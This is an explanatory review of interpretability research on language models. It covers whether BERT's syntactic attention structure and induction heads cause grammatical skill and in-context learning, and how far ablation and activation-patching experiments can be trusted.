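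If the two strategies compete, suppressing the structure at the start of training might let a model benefit from both. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed sooner than usual and the jump in UAS was larger. Lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, while the other strategy was developing, produced the worst models. When the researchers lifted it even later, UAS did not jump.

The benefit was small, and only the improvement in loss, from 1.77 to 1.75, was statistically significant. The gain in BLiMP was not. The researchers picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000 among the durations they tried, so part of the improvement may be luck. The improvement was gone by step 300,000, so brief suppression seems to have made BERT learn faster without making the final model better.

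### Is the structure necessary?

The scores support the claim that grammatical skill depends partly on the structure, which is weaker than Angelica Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for it. Guessing scores 0.5. At step 100,000, ordinary BERT scored 0.24 above chance and the penalised models scored 0.17 above it, so the penalised models kept about 70% of the skill. At step 300,000 the figures were 0.25 and 0.12, so they kept about half. The researchers themselves write that BERT eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it would normally use the structure for.

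The results for models released from the penalty after step 6,000 also suggest that the sudden jump in UAS is not strictly necessary. UAS did not jump in these models, but the researchers describe the damage to their loss, GLUE and BLiMP scores as limited. UAS may still have risen gradually, so this doesn't show that BERT can learn grammar without the structure.

The penalty may also have removed more than the structure it targeted. That structure consists of heads that specialise in particular relations, but the penalty applies to the largest weight in any head, specialised or not. It therefore discourages BERT from attending directly from a verb to its subject at all. A model that can't easily do this has less information for choosing between "builds" and "build", even if it doesn't matter whether one head or ten attend to the subject.

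Grammatically linked words are often next to each other. In tests by Clark and colleagues, always choosing the word after an adjective found the noun it modifies 68.3% of the time. Penalising attention between grammatically linked words therefore also penalises some attention to nearby words, which could explain why the penalised models attended more to distant words. They may have done badly on BLiMP because they made less use of nearby context of every kind.

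The penalty might also have removed less than the fall in UAS suggests. UAS is computed from the same attention weights that the penalty lowers, so it was almost certain to fall. BERT could still be using the links between words despite low attention between them, because information about a verb's subject can reach the verb through a third word if one head copies it there and another head picks it up.

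The researchers acknowledge that their intervention may have changed something else tied to the structure. They think this is unlikely to matter much because the penalty targets grammatical links so narrowly, and they allow that the real cause may be a closely related pattern rather than exactly the one they measured. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but it means no longer claiming that the specialised heads themselves are necessary.

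The experiment also can't show whether BERT needs the structure to *learn* grammar or only to *use* it, because the constant penalty was still in force when the researchers tested the models. Experiments on finished models help test the second possibility. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying several attention heads in a trained Pythia model made it better at matching verbs to their subjects when other words came between them. Those heads evidently affect how the finished model handles grammar, whatever part they played in its development.

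A component's role can also change during training. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), researchers replaced activations in early and late versions of the same models. On a task that involves comparing years, the effect on performance was positive early in training and strongly negative later. On subject-verb agreement, the effect barely changed, from +0.020 early in training to +0.022 later. This is some evidence that findings about subject-verb agreement carry over from one stage of training to another, although both effects were very small.

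### The experiment in GPT-2

Aoyama and Wilcox repeated the suppression in two-layer GPT-2 models, using a similar penalty at two strengths. UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero with the weaker penalty (λ = 0.001), and hardly rose with the stronger one (λ = 0.01). From the point where the structure would normally have formed, the ordinary model did best on BLiMP and the model with the stronger penalty did worst.

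Applying more of the penalty therefore did more harm, in a different kind of model and in another laboratory. This makes it less likely that the BERT result was due to chance across three seeds. But the GPT-2 experiment can't show which effect of the penalty caused the harm, because its penalty also discouraged all attention between linked words.

Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. The match is best around when the structure forms and then gets worse. The penalty tended to improve the match at the end of training, so it affects more than grammar test results. To see whether the syntactic heads were responsible for the poorer match, they ablated heads one at a time in ordinary models. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant correlation between how syntactic a head was and the effect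 of removing it. They suspect that the structure changes what the model learns later, which removing a head afterwards would not undo.

### A cleaner experiment

A better test would compare the original penalty with two others. One would discourage attention to words that are just as far away but not grammatically linked. The other would stop any head from specialising in one relation while leaving the model free to attend to linked words, for example by making different heads do it on different occasions. All three should raise the ordinary loss by the same amount. Here is how BLiMP scores should respond, depending on why the original penalty lowered them:

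| Reason for the original fall | Penalty on linked words | Penalty on unlinked words at the same distances | Penalty on specialisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT lost its specialised heads | Fall | Little change | Fall |
| BERT could not look directly at linked words | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| BERT made less use of nearby words in general | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Any penalty of this size does harm | Fall | Fall | Fall |

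The published experiments fill only the first column, in which every explanation predicts the same result.

*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) uses a control like the one in the second column on a trained model. Blocking heads tied to a grammatical relation from attending to some of the input tokens often lowered accuracy on that relation, while blocking randomly chosen heads from attending to the same number of tokens hardly changed it. The same kind of matching would work during training, as would clamping the heads' activations instead of penalising their attention.

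Some runs should apply each penalty only until ordinary BERT would have acquired the skill, and others only afterwards, to test separately whether the model needs the structure to learn the skill and whether it needs it to use the skill. If the structure is needed only for learning, a late penalty should do little damage. Scores for each of the 67 BLiMP tests would be more informative than the average. If scores fell only on pairs that depend on a direct link between words, such as a verb and its subject, it would probably be because the penalty had blocked information. A fall on other pairs would be better evidence that other grammatical skills build on the structure.

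## Does appearing together show a cause? The case of induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. They form in the same short stretch of early training in which the model becomes much better at using earlier text, an ability called in-context learning. The timing therefore doesn't show which came first, unlike in BERT, where the heads that link words by grammar formed shortly before the model got better at grammar. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most of this ability to learn in context in transformers of any size. Later experiments have confirmed part of the claim and weakened the rest.

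### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and the word "Mrs" later comes up again. An induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. In general, if token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just occurred again, the head favours B. The usual notation is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It normally takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about each token to the vector of the token after it. The vector for "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
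2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer compares "Mrs" with this added information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "Dursley", attends to it and raises its probability.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated once. Only the repetition can help a model predict the second half. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second half, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first half and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Its prefix-matching score is the share of its attention that goes to that token.

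### Two abilities with one name

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is the token-loss difference, which is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. If these averages are 2.9 and 2.5, the difference is 0.4, so the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e<sup>0.4</sup>) as much probability when it has more preceding text.

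The other measure is few-shot accuracy. The researcher writes a prompt with a few solved examples and an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and checks whether the model continues with "Cairo". Plain copying won't produce this answer, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues chose the first measure because it covers everything a model might take from a text, not just a few selected tasks. Much of the later disagreement comes from this choice.

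### The same window in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, each through a single training run. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. Some of the small models were "attention-only", meaning they lacked the feed-forward layers that normally process each token's vector between the attention layers.

In the ordinary models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window early in training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same window, when the loss curve also had a small bump. The ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

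The models' individual predictions also changed. On the opening of a *Harry Potter* book, they got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because the word after "Mrs" had so far been "Dursley". An induction head would cause exactly this mistake, so the mistake is better evidence than the timing alone.

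Olsson and colleagues cautioned that they had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous. They also suggested a possible confounder. Models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible, including induction heads.

Seeing the association in 34 models also adds much less confidence than 34 independent observations would. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, later found that when induction heads form depends on the number and length of the texts in each training step, but not on model size. Models trained alike should therefore form these heads at about the same time, and anything else that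 happens to all of them at that time will coincide with the heads in every model.

Oddly, the token-loss difference also ended up nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A two-layer model is unlikely to learn new tasks from examples as well as a model with 13 billion weights, so the similar values suggest that this measure does not track few-shot ability.

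### Moving the window and removing the heads

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In attention, each token has a key, a vector that later positions use to decide whether to attend to it. The researchers let every head mix each token's key with the key of the token before:

new key<sub>j</sub> = s × key<sub>j</sub> + (1 − s) × key<sub>j−1</sub>

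Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If s is 0.3, 70% of the key for "Dursley" comes from "Mrs", so a single head can find "Dursley" by looking for "Mrs". With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Barez and colleagues treat this as an intervention on the formation of induction heads. The result also counts against the proposed confounder, at least in small models, because a one-layer model can't combine heads from different layers. But the change gave every head access to the previous token, so it may have helped other mechanisms too.

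Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating them also reduced it in small models with feed-forward layers, but there the two kinds of layer interact, which makes the heads' share harder to work out. The researchers had no ablations for the large models. They graded their own evidence as follows:

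| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gives examples of induction heads that do more than copy. One head in the 40-layer model helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about a quarter if it had attended evenly. These examples make it plausible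 that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but a few examples can't show how much of that ability depends on them.

### Clamping activations throughout training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They used clamping, which holds chosen activations at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Clamping is more exact than the loss penalty used in the BERT experiments because the researcher sets the activations directly.

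They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences with two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two. Each model had to give the matching label. Labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

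A toy model shows how gradual learning can produce such a jump. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but single numbers show the same effect. Suppose a network must learn a, b and c so that their product is 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)<sup>2</sup>. Gradient descent changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because b and c are small. As the three numbers grow, each makes the others grow faster. The product takes about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.125 and only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. Clamping b and c at 1 from the start makes a grow at a rate of 0.9 immediately and removes the plateau.

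The researchers looked for the equivalents of a, b and c by clamping different parts of the induction mechanism in a model with one second-layer head:

| What they clamped | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Which token the previous-token head attends to | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | Still a sudden change, but in about 75,000 steps |
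| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and the copying | Nearly smooth |
| Everything needed to find the matching image | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together. The first layer has to pass information about each token to the next, and the induction head has to find the match and copy the right label to the output. Earlier researchers had often assumed that copying was easy. Singh and colleagues found that adding more labels slowed copying and adding more kinds of image slowed matching, and that either change alone delayed the jump.

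*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives similar evidence from another toy task. It describes a small model's training with 19 numbers, three of which together make an induction head. When only those three could change, the head still formed and the loss still dropped, slightly sooner than usual.

These results also help explain how two abilities could jump at the same time without one causing the other. If one ability depends on the product abc and another on abd, both may stay low until a and b have grown, then rise at about the same time. For example, induction heads and some other mechanism could both depend on the previous-token head.

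Singh and colleagues also found that ablating one head at a time can be misleading. In the model with all eight second-layer heads, removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and removing any other made almost no difference. But Head 3 reached 98% with the other seven removed, and those seven did about as well without it. The small effects of removing single heads therefore reflect redundancy and don't show that induction heads are unimportant.

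The study explains how induction heads form, but it could not show how much they contribute to in-context learning in language models. The only way to solve its task was to find a matching item and copy what followed it, so induction heads were bound to be important.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy

By this time researchers had found another kind of head that seemed to matter for few-shot tasks. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country". Researchers identify them with a version of activation patching:

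1. Record a head's average activation over many prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but give the head its average activation from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's function-vector score on that prompt is 0.15. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) averaged these scores over many tasks and compared the highest-scoring heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

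Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But the scores were correlated, and the top function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove some function-vector heads. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

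Ablating induction heads had hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, but with this precaution the two did about equal damage in models with more than 1 billion weights. Ablating function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, even when the top induction heads were spared. In the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so the earlier focus on small models had also been misleading.

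However, ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. The gap narrowed as model size increased. The two measures of in-context learning evidently capture different abilities.

Many of the top function-vector heads also score fairly high on induction, so if they contribute partly through induction, an ablation that spares them would not show it. The reverse test makes it less likely that induction explains their whole contribution, since function-vector heads that were not among the top induction heads still mattered a great deal.

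Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide large effects within the group that cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied three Pythia models on artificial tasks and found that some candidate function-vector heads support the correct answer while others work against it. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy in all six settings.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in models of about 3 billion weights and again found that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, while induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference. They also compared an ordinary model with one grown during training by duplicating its layers and one that runs the same block of layers twice. All three were trained on the same data in the same order. When they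 ablated a large enough share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads for few-shot tasks therefore depends partly on how its developers built it.

### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Even if a finished model hardly needs its induction heads for few-shot tasks, it may have needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might be a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function-vector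 mechanism.

But heads also stop doing induction for other reasons. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion weights. Induction appeared early in all of them, but which heads did it changed a lot during the rest of training, and some of the strongest early induction heads lost the induction pattern altogether. A head that first does induction and later carries function vectors may just be part of this turnover.

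Yin and Steinhardt wrote that future work could test their idea by removing induction heads during training.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, but their first attempts failed. They penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, much as the BERT researchers had penalised attention between grammatically linked words. The prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to copy anyway by attending to a neighbouring position. BERT may have compensated for its penalty in a similar way. Şahin's team also tried resetting each induction head to random weights whenever it formed, but the model then formed about three times as many as usual.

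The method that worked, HAPAX, removes the training incentive for copying. When a pair of tokens repeats in a text, the second token of the repeat does not count towards the loss. The model still receives the second "Mrs Dursley" as input, but its prediction of "Dursley" there does not affect the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. Şahin and colleagues used it to train a model with 1 billion weights, and trained an ordinary model on the same data for comparison.

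A model that learns from fewer tokens might be worse at copying simply because it has had less practice. The researchers therefore trained a control model for 5,000 steps in which they excluded the same number of tokens at random. At that point, the models' accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was:

- ordinary model: 93.7%
- random tokens excluded: 93.5%
- HAPAX: 13.3%

This is the kind of matched control that the BERT penalty experiment lacked. It shows that the choice of tokens, rather than their smaller number, prevented the copying.

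HAPAX also suppressed induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. Only one did in the HAPAX model, and it took 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model made the repeated token less likely.

If few-shot learning depended on the sudden formation of induction heads, the HAPAX model should have been much worse at it. Şahin and colleagues tested this on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of copying it from the prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the examples by chance. They therefore repeated the test with prompts in which no example had the correct answer.

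| Tasks | Ordinary model, usual prompts | HAPAX, usual prompts | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Neither kind of prompt gives a completely fair comparison. Copying an answer from the examples can raise a model's score on the usual prompts, but it always produces a wrong answer when the examples exclude the correct one. If the task is to label reviews as positive or negative and the correct answer is "positive", every example must then say "negative", and a model that follows the examples will get it wrong. On the sentiment task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, but this drop is little evidence of whether it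 could tell good reviews from bad ones.

The rows for word forms and translation are more informative because excluding the answer made almost no difference to them, so copying could not have helped or hurt much. The HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on both. It was usually far worse on tasks where the answer is in the prompt. When asked to choose the first of three words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

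In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference jumped as usual, while in the HAPAX model it got worse during training. When the measure included only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no jump and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model. The sudden improvement Olsson and colleagues saw was therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

Few-shot ability also did not appear together with induction heads, even in ordinary training, when it was measured on abstractive tasks with the answer excluded from the prompt. In two extra pairs of runs with other seeds, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, but their accuracy on these tasks stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose along with that of the HAPAX models. Yin and Steinhardt had seen few-shot accuracy start to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, but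 they used ordinary prompts, so some of that early rise may have come from copying answers.

### How much of the original claim remains

The evidence that induction heads cause copying is still good, but it comes mainly from ablations. HAPAX is weaker evidence because it removed the reward for copying by any means, which would have reduced both the heads and the copying even if neither affected the other. The failed penalty also shows that a model can learn to copy without the usual attention pattern. As Olsson and colleagues argued, induction heads also affect the token-loss difference in most of the models tested.

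The wider claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models now looks much weaker for few-shot tasks. HAPAX shows that a model can acquire abstractive few-shot abilities without many strong induction heads suddenly appearing.

It doesn't show that induction heads are unnecessary, because some weak ones remained. A small amount may be enough, just as a little vitamin C is enough to prevent scurvy. Part of what remained seems to come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues patched activations containing previous-token information from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and some of the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of training.

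A stricter version also excluded tokens if a *similar* pair had occurred earlier. It nearly eliminated copying, and accuracy on abstractive tasks with the usual prompts fell to 10.9%, about half the ordinary model's. This could mean that the remaining induction heads had been important for those tasks. But the stricter rule excluded 52.5% of the tokens, there was no control that excluded as many at random, and translation improved from 4.3% to 7.9%. The fall may just reflect the loss of useful training text.

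The experiment also doesn't show what ordinary models do. A model that never learns to copy may develop another way to do what ordinary models do partly by copying. In another ablation, removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage to the HAPAX model. This suggests that the two models had come to work differently, but it doesn't prove that the ordinary model relied on induction, because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word.

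The main comparison used one seed for each kind of training. Runs with two other seeds gave similar results, though they used different hardware and a different numerical precision. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights also gave similar results (25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for the ordinary model with the usual prompts). All of these models are small by current standards, and their accuracy on many of the tasks was low. A larger model might use induction heads for harder kinds of in-context learning that these models could not do at all.

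A direct test of the stepping-stone idea would keep the reward for copying and prevent only the induction heads from forming. Clamping might do this better than a penalty, but researchers would have to check that the model was not copying by another route. They would then check whether function-vector heads still formed on time, formed late, or did not form.

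## Can interventions on a network be trusted?

Much of the evidence about what induction heads do comes from ablating and patching them. Critics of these methods, many of whom also use them, have shown that an intervention can make an unused component look important or an important one look unused. They have also shown that the same results can fit several incompatible explanations.

### Activations the model never produces

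An intervention changes a value that later layers receive. If the new value never occurs in ordinary use, or never occurs alongside the other activations, the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

Even a simple ablation has this problem. Suppose an attention head always adds either 9 or 11 to one number in a token's vector, so only the difference between the two depends on the input. A researcher can remove that information in several ways:

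- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0, which is far outside its usual range.
- Mean ablation replaces it with 10, which is close to the usual values but never occurs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, so with 9 or 11. Both are ordinary values, but they may clash with what the rest of the model has computed from the actual input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers cut models down to the components needed for one task. They had to keep more components when they replaced the others with zeros than with their means. But Morcos and colleagues found that zero ablation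 did significantly less damage than mean ablation in image classifiers. This may be because units in such networks are often at zero anyway. No replacement value is best for every network, so a result that appears with only one value is weak evidence.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also distinguishes total ablations, like the three above, from partial ones. Replacing an activation with its value on a matched prompt is a partial ablation. If the two prompts are about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, the new activation may still indicate that the text is about a landmark. The test then measures only the importance of whatever differs between the prompts.

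*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three more elaborate kinds of intervention. One adds the difference between two classes' average activations, one replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and one patches a learned part of the activation vector. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

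To show why this can matter, Grant and colleagues constructed a tiny network that receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and computes three units, setting any negative result to 0:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than 0 and "B" otherwise. There are two natural inputs of each class. The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show what happens when a researcher adds this difference to the B inputs:

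| Input | a, b, c, d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention changes both answers to A, as intended, but the answer to the first B input changes only because of unit 3, which is never active on a natural input.

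The side effects can also stay hidden. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, that depends on a signal from the context. Normally the signal has to exceed 1.25 to produce C, but for the first shifted input 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only signals weaker than 0.75 would not notice this difference.

One remedy is to move each altered activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations. Unit 3 then stays off and the answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused the change. However, the remedy also cancels the change for the second B input, even though that change worked through a unit the network normally uses for A. In both cases the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A inputs' activations. The network does not classify even this average as A, so an activation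 can lie between natural ones and still be unnatural.

Not all unnatural activations are harmful. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 50 makes no difference to them. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. They also reduced the problem by adding a term to the search for what to patch, so that it favours altered activations that resemble natural ones. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99% of patches still had the expected effect. A shorter distance makes it less likely that an unused unit will switch on, but does not rule it out. The researchers have no general test for harmful cases.

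### Other components compensate

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the token the model favours, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

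For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation on the favoured token's score was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though an ablation can also deprive later layers of information they need. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the favoured token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 1.0 to the score would lower it by only about 0.3.

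The name "Hydra effect" suggests that other parts take over the missing layer's work, but the measured effect of an ablation may also shrink because the next layer corrects less. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even when nobody intervenes. They compared the vectors that layers add, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If two such vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Ablating the first layer may also remove this cancellation, which would reduce the measured effect from 1.0 to 0.8.

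Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensated for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from LayerNorm, a step that divides a token's vector by a measure of its size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the vector smaller, so LayerNorm scales up what remains. If the correct token's score is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head should leave 9.5. Scaling this up by 2% gives 9.69, so the score falls by only 0.31.

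The choice of ablation also affects how often LayerNorm scales up the rest of the vector. For one head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where it contributed most. LayerNorm scaled up the rest on 100% of these tokens after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resample ablation.

A small effect from an ablation therefore doesn't show that a component is idle. Researchers can check whether it is by holding later components at their original values, or by also ablating the possible backups, as Singh and colleagues did with induction heads. The small total effect is still an accurate measure of what would happen if a developer deleted only that component.

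### Patching through a dormant pathway

A concept may be spread over many units, so researchers often patch a single direction in an activation vector instead of the whole vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's output as intended even if the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs.

Their toy network has three units between its input and its output. Units 1 and 3 copy the input x, while unit 2 is always 0. The output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3, which equals x. Unit 1 varies with x but has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. Changing unit 2 would change the output, though unit 2 stays at 0 for every input.

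Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and patches in values from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). One option is to patch only the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together. Their sum has to change from 1 to 5 while the difference between them stays the same, so the patch adds 2 to each:

| What the researcher patches | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
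| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 separately | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch makes the network behave as if its input had been 5, but in ordinary runs only unit 3 carries the input to the output. The patch switches on unit 2 using the information from unit 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They patched between sentences that mention the two names in a different order to make the model choose the wrong name. They found the direction to patch using distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that changes the output in the intended way, whether or not the model normally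 uses that direction.

They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
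| The token's whole vector after that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within the layer removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect later layers eliminated most of this effect. That would be expected if the removed part supplied the information and a dormant part produced the effect. The direction in the token's vector easily passed the same check.

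Researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They consider such directions to be real facts about how a network represents information. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' roles in the toy network depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the axes can make the misleading direction the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because their own studies routinely achieve much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components may carry the same signal, so one that removes half the preference still matters.

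Wu and colleagues also argue that the check in the table would reject even unit 3 of the toy network. They calculate that patching only the part of unit 3's direction that can affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they use a vector shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. With the right length, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the toy network has only one output and so only one direction that can affect it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works in larger models.

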